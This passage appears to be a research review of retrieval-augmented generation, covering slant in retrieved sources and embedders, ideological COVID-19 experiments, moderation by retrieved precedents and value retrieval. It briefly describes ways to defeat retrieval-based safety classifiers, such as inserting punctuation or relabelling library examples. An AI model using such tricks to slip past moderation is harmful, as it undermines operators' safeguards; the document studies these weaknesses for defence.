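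Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as AI-written. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

These figures depend on the detector's accuracy. In the researchers' own tests, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts and caught all 200 texts they had generated with recent models. But it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited and flagged no human ones, the true share would be about 23% (0.16 / 0.686). This estimate is rough, because the researchers assumed that all 105 articles were AI-written, and other kinds of page may be easier or harder to detect.

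False alarms are a smaller concern. None of the 200 human texts was flagged, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 1.5% unlikely for similar texts. But those texts all dated from before 2022, so the result is weak evidence about pages that a person wrote recently and then polished with a chatbot.

AI-written pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages contained more errors. But such pages can repeat one model's mistakes, which another model may then cite as outside evidence. Ranking may make this more common. *User First Intelligence* describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues of questions about subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for search rank.

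Blocking the 35 sites with the most flagged pages would remove only a quarter of all flagged pages. Two thirds of the sites with any flagged page had just one. Some flagged pages were on government and established news sites, which few operators would want to block entirely.

### Data voids and Grokipedia

Weak sources are most likely to be used in a data void, a topic with so few reliable sources that a search returns whatever has been published. A void can be as short as a few hours. In December 2025, before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua had fought, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. The AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had declared him the winner. Google showed AI Overviews for only 8.1% of the trending searches tested, possibly as a precaution against this kind of error.

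Other voids last much longer because few people write about the subject. Anyone who wants to influence a model's answers can publish pages to fill them, and an encyclopedia written by AI can fill many at once. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, consists of articles generated by its model Grok. In January 2026 the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, and found nine citations of Grokipedia in the answers, mostly on obscure topics.

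OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search aims to draw on a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints. It said it filters links associated with severe harms, and that citations let users see which sources informed an answer. But a filter for severe harms would probably let through an encyclopedia article with an ordinary factual error. Citations help only users who check them, and readers are least likely to know that a source is wrong when the topic is obscure.

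ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in a newspaper's test, but the test was small and the newspaper chose the questions, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT relies on Grokipedia in normal use. The problem extends beyond OpenAI and beyond very obscure subjects. Grossman and colleagues asked Gemini what each current member of the US Congress and each losing runner-up was known for. Gemini cited Grokipedia more often than ordinary Google search listed it, and cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than search listed them.

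## How a slanted collection shifts answers

When Gemini cites Grokipedia more often and congress.gov less often, its answers may change a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how closely the model follows what it retrieves. Researchers measure this by controlling the slant of the retrieved documents and recording how much the answers change.

Kim and colleagues treated a RAG system as three parts (collection, embedder and model) and measured the slant of each on gender and politics. They used the same scale for all three parts so that they could compare them.

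### A scale from −1 to 1

The score compares two groups, such as women and men, or conservative and liberal views. It averages over a set S of documents or answers:

b = (1/|S|) × Σ (b₁(x) − b₂(x))

Here b₁(x) is 1 if item x relates to the first group and 0 otherwise, and b₂(x) does the same for the second group. If 75 of 100 answers name a woman and 25 name a man, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An item that relates to both groups, or to neither, counts as zero.

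Kim and colleagues calculated four such scores:

- Corpus bias, C_b, covers every document in the collection.
- Embedder bias, E_b, covers the top document retrieved for each question. It includes any slant in the collection, because an embedder can only retrieve what is there.
- Model bias, L_b, covers the model's answers without retrieval.
- System bias, R_b, covers its answers when it has the top document.

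They then proposed a simple relation between the last three:

R_b = s·E_b + L_b + ε

The sensitivity, s, is the share of a change in the retrieved documents that appears in the answers. When s is 1, the answers shift as much as the documents do, and when s is 0, they do not shift. The remainder, ε, covers all other effects, such as when a document is so irrelevant that the model answers from its parametric knowledge instead.

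The gender test had 145 questions that could be answered correctly with a man's or a woman's name, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The political test had 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. For example, the options for a question about how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses were a better standard of living or lost jobs.

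Six models took both tests: three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Without documents, all six named men far more often than women, with scores between −0.51 and −0.67. On politics, the Llama models and Mistral leaned strongly liberal (−0.81 to −0.89), while the Gemma models were at or near the centre. The standard embedder also leaned male (−0.25) and liberal (−0.43).

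GPT-4o-mini labelled the documents with political scores, which are rough. In a small check, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time. The humans agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so much of the difficulty lies in the task. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues object in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a model used as a judge may have its own biases. For gender, they instead use biographies already labelled by gender and multiple-choice questions that need no judge.

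### Retraining the embedder

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the embedder to vary the slant of the retrieved documents. The training moved questions closer to documents about women, or with conservative views, and further from documents about men or with liberal views. They produced 60 versions for each test by varying how much of the embedder they changed and how long they trained it. They picked 20 per test that covered the range of slants and connected each one to all six models, which made 240 systems.

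System bias rose linearly with embedder bias for every model, but much more steeply for some than for others. The table gives a rough slope for each model, calculated from two published points, one with the standard embedder and one where system bias reaches zero. For Llama 8B on gender, system bias was −0.62 at an embedder bias of −0.25 and zero at an embedder bias of 0.38, so the slope is about 1.0 (0.62 / 0.63).

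| Model | Gender: embedder bias that gives zero | Gender: rough slope | Politics: embedder bias that gives zero | Politics: rough slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Llama 70B | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Llama 405B | 0.32 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.38 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

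Answers about gender were more sensitive than answers about politics. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to vary the famous people they name. The format of the test may also matter. The model can copy a name from a passage about Whitney Houston, but it has to work out which option fits a passage about wages.

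The embedder, with 109 million parameters, could offset the gender bias of a model with 405 billion. Training one version took less than two hours on a single graphics processor and did little harm to ordinary searches. The original embedder scored 0.526 on a standard relevance measure, while the versions that brought the system's bias to zero scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics. An operator that rents its model and cannot retrain it could therefore still shift its answers cheaply by retraining the embedder, without changing any documents.

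### Why neutral documents are not enough

Most of the embedder biases in the table that bring the system to zero are positive, so those embedders favour women or conservative views. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of −0.4 towards naming men, and the remainder is zero. Setting the system bias to zero gives:

0 = 0.8 × E_b − 0.4, so E_b = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

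An embedder bias of 0.5 means that 75% of the top documents are about women. If every answer names one person, the results for other mixes are:

| Top documents about women | E_b | R_b | Answers that name a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.4 | 30% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.4 | 70% |

With an even mix of documents, the retrieved text favours neither men nor women, so the answers reflect the model's own preference and only 30% name a woman. The collection has to favour women to offset that preference. Kim and colleagues call this reverse-biasing the embedder.

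The correction has a limit because embedder bias cannot exceed 1. If the sensitivity in the example were 0.3, the required embedder bias would be 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33, which is impossible. When the remainder is zero, a collection can cancel a model's slant only if the sensitivity is at least as large as the slant. In additional tests, Kim and colleagues found that no embedder could remove the political lean of one model, Qwen 2 7B.

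Real systems fit the equation less closely than the example does. Llama 405B had a political bias of −0.81 without documents and a slope of about 1, so an embedder bias of roughly 0.81 should have been needed to offset it. An embedder bias of 0.04, close to neutral, was enough, which implies a remainder of about 0.77, nearly as large as the model's own bias. The instructions may explain part of this, because the political prompt included the words "based on the CONTEXT" only when a document was supplied. The straight line describes how answers move when the documents change, but measuring a model's bias without documents does not show how much correction it needs.

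The right correction also changes with the model. Suppose an operator set its embedder's bias to 0.53 to offset Mistral's political lean, then switched to Llama 405B. By the rough figures in the table, the system bias would be about 1.0 × (0.53 − 0.04) ≈ 0.49 in the conservative direction. With the standard embedder it was 0.47 in the liberal direction, so the old correction would produce a nearly equal slant the other way. An operator whose provider updates the model would have to repeat the measurement each time.

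A model's lean can also persist in the parts of an answer that its document does not support. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 21,727 US news articles and one question about each. Depending on the model, between 7.8% and 21.3% of the answer sentences had no support in the article or contradicted it. A classifier labelled 67.5% of these sentences left-leaning, and 63.2% when the article came from a right-leaning source. The classifier was only moderately accurate and was trained on whole articles rather than single sentences, so it may itself have been biased. But the small gap between the two figures suggests that the article's slant had little influence on what the models invented.

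### Changing the mix of documents

Retraining the embedder is an indirect way to change what a model reads, and a curator would more often change the collection. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such changes with two small collections, one with 176 documents about men and 176 about women, and the other with 1,282 liberal and 1,282 conservative documents. They varied the proportions and measured Llama 405B's answers.

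System bias also rose linearly with corpus bias, both for the standard embedder and for the one that had brought system bias to zero. The linear relationship did not hold for a heavily altered embedder, probably because it keeps finding documents from its favoured side until very few are left, so the mix of the whole collection matters less. Small departures from an even mix did not require a new embedder, which is convenient for a collection that changes every week.

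These collections contained only documents closely related to the questions. In an ordinary collection, a curator could add documents from an underrepresented side and see no change, because the added documents rank too low to reach the model. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when they picked at random among the top three or top eight documents. The slant barely changed, because most of the top eight leaned the same way.

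Their systems also retrieved only one document per question, while most real systems retrieve several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues first reproduced the straight line for one document by reordering search results instead of retraining the embedder. They then extended it to two, three and five documents in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026):

R_b = w₁·E₁ + w₂·E₂ + … + w_k·E_k + L_b + ε

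Each position in the list has its own bias, E, and its own weight, w. The researchers estimated the weights by testing many combinations of slants on four open models. In 17 of 24 settings, the resulting equation predicted the results of combinations that had not been used to fit it. Each position mattered less as the list grew, and some weights were negative, so a document in one of those positions pushed answers slightly away from its own side.

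The order of documents can tilt an answer even when equal numbers favour each side. Suppose a model has a bias of −0.4, where negative values favour men, and gives a weight of 0.5 to the first document and 0.3 to the second. If the first always favours women and the second always favours men, the system bias is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.2. Swapping the two documents changes the system bias to −0.6.

### Stereotypes in the collection

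The gender and political tests concern preferences between acceptable answers, but an answer that relies on a stereotype may harm the people it describes. Researchers often test for stereotyping with BBQ, a set of questions about short scenarios, some matching a stereotype and others reversing it.

Zhao and colleagues describe a multilingual study that used a collection built from several sets of stereotyped text, including BBQ, to answer BBQ questions. The answers often amplified the bias in the documents, and the effect also appeared in Chinese and Japanese. Since the collection included text from BBQ, the retrieved text probably matched the questions unusually well. An ordinary collection, in which stereotypes are scattered among other material, might have a weaker effect.

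Hu and colleagues used a similar design for classification, question answering and free writing, with one part of each dataset as the collection and another as the test. Zhao and colleagues report that Hu's team found that even a small amount of biased material could significantly influence the answers. Hu's team also found that documents which appeared unbiased could weaken a model's trained restraint. Removing the obviously prejudiced documents may therefore not return a model to how it behaved without retrieval.

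The linear relation offers one explanation for amplification, which is that the effects of the documents and the model add up when both lean the same way. In the gender test, the standard embedder scored −0.25 and Llama 8B scored −0.52, but together they scored −0.62, which is more skewed than either. A claim that retrieval amplifies bias is incomplete without a stated baseline, because the result can depend on which one is used. In the politics test, the same model scored −0.85 alone and −0.50 with documents, so its answers were more slanted than the documents (−0.43) but less slanted than those it gave without retrieval.

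### The COVID-19 experiments

In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied paragraph-length medical answers rather than choices between two options. They collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, and the others followed accepted scientific standards.

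The researchers looked for groups of words that tend to occur together and used them to place the articles along several dimensions. An expert then interpreted the two ends of each dimension. The researchers kept three dimensions and took five articles from each end, so the models drew on 30 of the 1,117 articles.

For each question, a filter kept only the passages from the chosen end of the chosen dimension. The system then retrieved the three closest passages and gave them to one of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered each question five times. The researchers compared the combined answers with the reference articles in both meaning and wording, using cosine similarity.

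Answers usually resembled the articles more closely with retrieval than without it. For the articles that endorsed disputed treatments, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87, and similarity in wording from 0.66 to 0.72. Similarity in meaning rose for five of the six groups of articles and stayed level for the sixth. The researchers concluded that models align their answers with the ideology of the texts they retrieve.

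The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The filter ensured that the model saw only one viewpoint, so the results do not show what happens when a search over a mixed collection returns both. The retrieval prompt also told the model to use only the retrieved text and ignore its prior knowledge, while the prompt without retrieval told it to draw on that knowledge. A model that followed these instructions would produce this result whatever it would otherwise have said about the drugs.

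The most serious problem is that similar texts can still disagree, as with the summaries from Baidu and Google, so a similarity score can be misleading. In the researchers' own example, without any retrieved documents, Gemini rejected the drug combination under the plain prompt but called it potentially effective under a second prompt, which described the viewpoint and told the model to reflect it. Yet between these two prompts, Gemini's average similarity in meaning to the articles endorsing disputed treatments fell from 0.81 to 0.75, the opposite direction to the change in opinion. The average covers many answers, however, and the example is only one.

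Some of the groups did not represent opposing opinions. One dimension had articles endorsing disputed drugs at one end and articles about the pandemic's effects on mental health at the other. A rise in similarity to the mental health articles mostly shows that the answers stayed on the subject.

In a follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) tested the same four models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. Similarity was generally lowest at 0.1, and with the prompt that described the viewpoint it peaked at about 0.5. The differences were statistically significant but small. Qwen had the highest scores, and its similarity in meaning stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 at every temperature.

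The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than temperature, with effect sizes of 0.57 to 0.70 compared with 0.16 to 0.24. Telling GPT-4o-mini to stay strictly neutral made its answers less similar to the articles, but it changed the wording more than the meaning. Operators therefore can't assume that asking for neutrality will cancel the effect of a one-sided set of documents. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measures may be insufficient and that human evaluation may be needed. A more convincing test would be to search the whole mixed collection without a filter and have doctors judge whether each answer recommends the drug.

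### Whether newer models behave the same way

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, even in the studies published in 2026. Those studies therefore repeat the finding but don't show whether it holds for the systems people use now.

The older results on model size are also mixed. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow the retrieved text more closely, and the political slopes of the three Llama models rise with size. But the larger Gemma was less sensitive than the smaller one. Salari and colleagues suggest the opposite, that larger models with more knowledge of their own are harder to sway. Their evidence is weaker because they compared models from different companies, whose models differ in much more than size.

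Current assistants also work differently from the tested systems. An agent can search again after reading a one-sided page, and a long answer can present both sides of the minimum wage debate instead of choosing one. The exact slopes are therefore poor guides to how a current product behaves. An operator can still use the method by changing the mix of documents, asking the same questions again and measuring how far the answers move.

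### What "balanced" could mean

An operator that can measure slant still has to decide what result it wants. The experiments mostly treat a score of zero, meaning equal numbers of answers for each group, as the goal. Zhao and colleagues caution that this is not a general standard of fairness and that it comes from the design of their test, in which both answers are equally plausible. They also note that a system that refuses every question gets a perfect score of zero.

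Equal numbers can be sensible when an assistant picks examples of people and no answer is better than another, but the right proportion is still open to argument. In a profession that was closed to women for centuries, a list of the most famous members will contain mostly men, and an even split would misrepresent the profession's history. Zhao and colleagues avoid occupations in their gender dataset where real-world proportions could systematically favour one answer, but an assistant that answers questions about history cannot avoid such occupations.

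For medical questions, including equal numbers of articles from each side can be dangerous. According to the follow-up, the COVID-19 collection contained 116 articles promoting disputed treatments and 991 that followed accepted standards. To make the numbers equal, a curator would have to discard 875 of the 991, or 88%. An AI assistant answering a patient would then be as likely to retrieve an article promoting hydroxychloroquine as one based on sound evidence.

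Representing views by the weight of evidence avoids this, but counting articles does not measure evidence. Many of the 991 articles concern how the virus spreads or what causes the disease, not whether a particular drug works. A single large randomised trial can outweigh dozens of small studies without control groups. Someone with medical expertise has to weigh the evidence and revise that judgement when new trials appear, and any mistakes they make will affect the collection. For factual questions, weight of evidence is still the most defensible standard, because the curator can give reasons that others can check.

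Evidence cannot settle every political question. Research can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but not whether better pay justifies losing them. On such questions, an operator can include the main positions or choose one and disclose the choice. A trade union's assistant may reasonably argue for higher wages if users know the union selected the documents. Equal treatment of both sides matters more for a public body, because its users include supporters of both and may have no alternative.

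Disclosure has to cover the ranking as well as the documents. The union could publish a list with equal numbers of articles for and against, but use a retrained embedder that nearly always retrieves the articles in favour. Reranking can also hide a preference, or correct one. *Fair RAG* (2026) describes a reranker that builds its results towards a target mix of groups, and a further step that adjusts the model's output to reduce any remaining skew. Someone has to set the target, so an operator that uses the software should publish the target and the reasons for choosing it.

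## Rules, values and moderation examples kept in the index

In the experiments on slant, the retrieved documents supplied the content of the answers. An operator can also index documents about conduct, such as policies, past decisions or descriptions of people's values, and have the system retrieve the ones that fit each case.

A short policy does not need retrieval, because the whole text fits in the model's input. Retrieval becomes more useful as the number of rules grows. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on images that might break one of 11 policies on matters such as hate, spam and illegal activity. The paper measured precision (the share of flagged images that really broke a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking images that the system flagged), and combined them into an F1 score with a maximum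 of 1.

With all 11 policies in its input, GPT-4o scored 0.584. When the system instead retrieved the most similar earlier case, with its policy and the reasoning behind the decision, the score rose to 0.726. The score for spam rose from 0.290 to 0.659, while the score for sexual images fell slightly. The test does not show how much of the gain came from the shorter input, because the retrieved case also contained reasoning that the list of policies lacked.

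### Moderation by retrieved examples

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, used retrieval at Meta to decide whether a prompt sent to a generative AI system is safe. Their library holds example prompts, each with a vector, a label ("safe" or "unsafe") and a short explanation written by a language model. The system handles a new prompt in four steps:

1. It computes the prompt's vector.
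2. It retrieves the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones.
3. It gives the prompt and the four examples to a classifier, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned for this task.
4. It reads off the probability that the classifier's answer is "unsafe".

The main baseline was the same Llama model, fine-tuned without retrieval. The researchers scored both systems by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall at every cut-off and has a maximum of 1. Both systems scored 1.000 on ordinary test prompts. Averaged over these prompts and versions of them disguised with typos, extra punctuation and similar tricks, the system with retrieval scored 0.938 and the baseline 0.908.

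The library mattered much more on unfamiliar material. On a dataset that mixed unsafe prompts with ordinary image captions, Class-RAG scored 0.229 with its original library. Adding 1,691 examples raised the score to 0.791 without any retraining. The test was favourable because many of the added examples came from the same dataset as the test prompts. An operator facing a new kind of abuse may have only a handful of examples. Chen and colleagues estimate that library edits take effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

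In another test, the researchers swapped every label in the classifier's library and removed the explanations. The classifier switched its verdict to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. For an operator of such a system, it is therefore much easier to forbid something by editing the library than to permit it.

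A newer study, *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how well Class-RAG adapts to a change of policy. Its system, built for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, has no classifier at the final step. A model first extracts the main claim and the most telling phrases from a post. Software then retrieves the 16 closest past cases and counts their labels as votes, ignoring any case whose similarity falls below a minimum set for that case. The post receives the most common label, or goes to a human moderator if no case is close enough.

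The researchers tested it on posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change then exempted some content, such as legal information and factual accounts of one individual, and lowered the risk level of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives averages across the four levels.

| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
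|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |

Class-RAG's accuracy fell slightly more than the fine-tuned model's, even though its library is editable. A rough calculation suggests that its decisions barely changed. If a system is right 79% of the time and its decisions stay the same when a new policy changes the correct label for a fifth of the posts, it will be right about 63% of the time (0.79 × 0.8), plus any old mistakes that the new policy happens to make correct. The exemptions made the policy more lenient, which is the direction in which Class-RAG's classifier had been less responsive to swapped labels.

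The comparison comes from CaseLaw's own developers, and it measures only how well each system adapts without retraining. The fine-tuned model would probably recover if someone retrained it on the new labels.

Lu and colleagues also found that the library's size and make-up affect performance. CaseLaw's F1 score rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. With 40,000 cases, the score was only 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and 69.5% when three quarters of the cases were near-duplicates. A team that responds to each incident by adding dozens of similar refusals could therefore make its library worse.

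### A rule changed in one day

Suppose the housing association's assistant also writes notices for the stairwell, and the association forbids notices that accuse people. To judge a request, the software retrieves the five most similar past cases, ignores any with a similarity below 0.80 and follows the majority. One morning, a tenant asks for a notice warning neighbours about a man who pretends to read gas meters. These are the closest cases, with invented scores:

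| Past case | Decision | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Notice accusing a neighbour of stealing parcels | Refuse | 0.86 |
| Notice calling a tenant a cheat | Refuse | 0.84 |
| Reminder to lock the front door | Allow | 0.82 |
| Poster with a photo of a suspected thief | Refuse | 0.81 |
| Notice about a lost cat | Allow | 0.62 |

The cat notice is too distant to count, so the assistant refuses by three votes to one. The tenant complains, and the policy team adds a clause: "Notices may warn about a type of fraud if they identify nobody." It also adds three approved cases, which are warnings about callers posing as electricity staff (similarity 0.94), fake parcel messages (0.90) and bogus roofers (0.88).

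When the tenant asks again that afternoon, the five closest cases are the three new approvals and two refusals. The vote is now three to two in favour, so the assistant writes the notice. The software also gives the assistant the new clause, so it leaves out details that would identify the man.

The number of new cases matters. If the team had added only the warning about electricity staff, the five closest cases would have been three refusals and two approvals, and the assistant would still have refused. In a library with hundreds of old refusals on the subject, even three new cases might not be enough. Lu and colleagues therefore have moderators search by similarity and keyword for existing cases that a new rule affects, and relabel them.

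The edit can also allow too much. A request to warn neighbours that "Mr Novak from flat 12" pretends to read gas meters may be nearly as close to the three new approvals as a request that names no one, because adding a name barely changes the sentence's meaning. The vote could then approve an accusation that the policy still forbids. To prevent this, the team should add refused cases that differ from the approved ones only in naming someone, and rerun a set of old requests before the edit goes live.

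### Values taken from surveys

An institution can't decide what its users value the way the association decides which notices to allow. In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025) tried to make a model's answers fit different cultures by retrieving descriptions of real people's values. They used the World Values Survey, in which 97,221 people worldwide answered questions about topics such as trust, religion and politics between 2017 and 2022.

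A language model turns each respondent's answers into a profile of their values and writes a separate summary of demographic details such as age, country and education. To predict another person's opinion, the system compares demographic summaries, retrieves the 100 most similar respondents and reranks them. The model then uses the value profiles of the top three to predict the person's answer.

The researchers tested this on surveys from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa, reducing the answers to two options, such as agree or disagree. The table gives GPT-4o mini's average accuracy.

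| What the model received with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 49.7% |
| Five example answers | 51.2% |
| The person's demographic details | 57.6% |
| Demographic details and five example answers | 57.2% |
| Demographic details and three retrieved profiles | 62.0% |

Retrieval gave the best result, but it was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than using the demographic details alone. The full system did little better than chance (50%) for China (53.9%) and Latin America (50.3%). Adding more profiles did not help, and average accuracy fell to 60.7% with ten.

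*Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, adds a map of how values relate to one another. Several simulated people with similar profiles answer the question, and another model combines their answers. The method beat competing ones on regional surveys with four different models.

Predicting survey answers more accurately may not improve a model's conversations. In *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, Lee, Yi and colleagues object that multiple-choice tests measure a model's knowledge of values rather than the values expressed in its free writing, and that these tests overlook differences within a culture.

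Survey data can also blur differences between cultures. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate versions of a model on World Values Survey data for ten cultures, then tested how well each version recognised what people in each culture find offensive. The versions often failed to do best on their own culture. Training also affected factual knowledge. A basic Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 35.1% to 19.7% after training on Turkish data. Retrieval avoids this damage because it leaves the weights unchanged, but a system that retrieves the same survey answers has the same limited information about each culture.

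The most serious misuse would be to present a group's typical answer as an individual's own view. In one of the examples in *ValuesRAG*, the person is a married American Protestant aged 63, and the question is whether sex before marriage is wrong. The retrieved profiles include a divorced man of 60 with progressive politics and a married man of 63 who favours political moderation. Both are demographically similar to the person, but neither man's profile shows what that person thinks. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not always capture an individual's true values and that matching people by demographics risks profiling them. An assistant that is already talking to someone can ask for that person's view. The method is easier to defend for estimating how opinions vary across a population.

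### Retrieved examples of good answers

A collection can also contain examples for the model to imitate. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tried this with a version of Llama 2 that had only been pretrained. Such a model may respond to a question by listing similar questions. Han built a collection of 9,716 requests with answers from ChatGPT and retrieved about nine pairs for each new request, placing the most relevant pairs closest to the request. The model then continued the pattern by answering.

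GPT-4 compared Llama 2's answers to 300 requests with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 answer. All the Llama 2 versions had 13 billion parameters.

| Version of Llama 2 | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only, no examples | 11.4% |
| Pretrained only, about 11 random examples | 62.9% |
| Pretrained only, about 9 retrieved examples | 78.4% |
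| Meta's fine-tuned chat version | 84.1% |

Randomly chosen examples of good answers produced most of the improvement, adding 51.5 percentage points. Choosing relevant examples added another 15.5.

Later studies disagree about whether examples can replace fine-tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that fine-tuned models still did better in most cases, while *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found that large models given examples could surpass fine-tuned models of the same size. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) found that a model does not always need the examples throughout its answer, so an operator can save computation by dropping them partway through. Most operators now start from a model that its developer has already aligned, so they are more likely to use examples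 to adjust its conduct than to create it.

### When the right rule has no effect

A rule cannot influence a decision if the system fails to retrieve it. If a prohibition is missing, the request looks permitted, whereas a missing fact may leave the answer visibly incomplete. Users can also deliberately cause retrieval to fail. Inserting punctuation into the prompts cut Class-RAG's score from 0.791 to 0.318 on the unfamiliar dataset, even with the enlarged library. Part of the drop probably occurred because the altered prompts no longer matched the right examples.

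CaseLaw's referral to a human moderator helps when no case is close enough, but not when the system finds plenty of similar cases and misses the exception that applies. This can happen if, for instance, the exception ranks seventeenth and the software retrieves only 16. An operator should therefore put its few most important rules in every input and leave only the more specialised ones to retrieval.

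Retrieved rules can also conflict. Han asked the model for a brutal "roast" full of swearing. Of the five closest examples, two were requests that ChatGPT had refused, including one for a dirty joke, and three were harmless requests that it had answered. The model sometimes declined politely and sometimes insulted the user, and Han suspects the mixed examples were the cause. Following the majority of the retrieved examples gives a more consistent result, but it favours the rule with more cases nearby, which may not be the more important one. A policy team can avoid some conflicts by stating which rule takes priority and by removing rules that newer ones have replaced.

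Even when the right rule reaches the model, the model may misapply it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, released in October 2025, that label content according to a policy that the operator supplies and can revise without retraining. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, and GPT-5 was right 43.2% of the time. The models were given the policies, so retrieval cannot explain the errors. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks.

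A citation does not prove that the model followed the cited rule. Chen and colleagues trained their classifier to give its verdict first and the citation and reasoning afterwards, which makes it faster, but the explanation can then cite an example that played no part in the verdict. An operator can test whether a rule affects a decision by removing the rule and repeating the request.

### Policies taught in training

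A policy that developers train into the weights needs no retrieval. Lowet and Kurzeja's *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes training a set of principles into small additions to a model's weights. The training included no harmful requests, yet the additions made the model better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. They worked better than written instructions, particularly when the input was long or the attack was spread over several turns. A retrieved rule would probably have similar trouble in long conversations, since it is also text in the input.

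Policies trained into a model are slower to change than rules kept in the index. When one model both interprets content and applies the policy, each policy change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training, according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026). In that paper's design, one model describes the content and another judges the description, so only the second needs retraining when the policy changes.

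Models can also learn a policy unevenly. In *C3AI* (2025), fine-tuned models followed specific prohibitions, such as avoiding harmful content, better than broad aims such as benefiting humanity. An operator that keeps its rules in the index can at least reword a rule that works badly and retest it the same day.

Supplying rules as text can be combined with training. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method that applies written principles without training and is particularly effective at reducing rare but serious violations. Its outputs can later serve as training data, so a developer could try out a rule as text before training a model on it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on many different sets of principles so that it learns to apply whichever set it is given. This could make models less likely to ignore a retrieved rule, but the system still has to retrieve it.

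## What the model brings that the collection does not control

A system can retrieve the passages its curator intended and still give an answer the curator did not want. The model's own lean was one reason for this in the linear relation that Kim and colleagues reported. The model's weights also influence whether it adopts a passage's claims, which of two publishers it favours, and whether it refuses a dangerous request.

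### When a document overrides what the model knows

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured how often a false passage displaces an answer the model would otherwise have got right. They first had each model answer 3,629 questions about dated news events without any passage, and counted a question as known to a model if the model answered it correctly. They then asked again with a short passage written like a news report. One version supported the correct answer, one supported a plausible false answer, and one left the question open.

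The basic prompt warned that the passage might be wrong. It told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge. The table shows how often five models still gave the false answer about events from before their training data ended. The last two columns show the results with a stronger warning, discussed below.

| Model | Known, basic prompt | Unknown, basic prompt | Known, stronger warning | Unknown, stronger warning |
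|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% | 13.8% | 44.0% |
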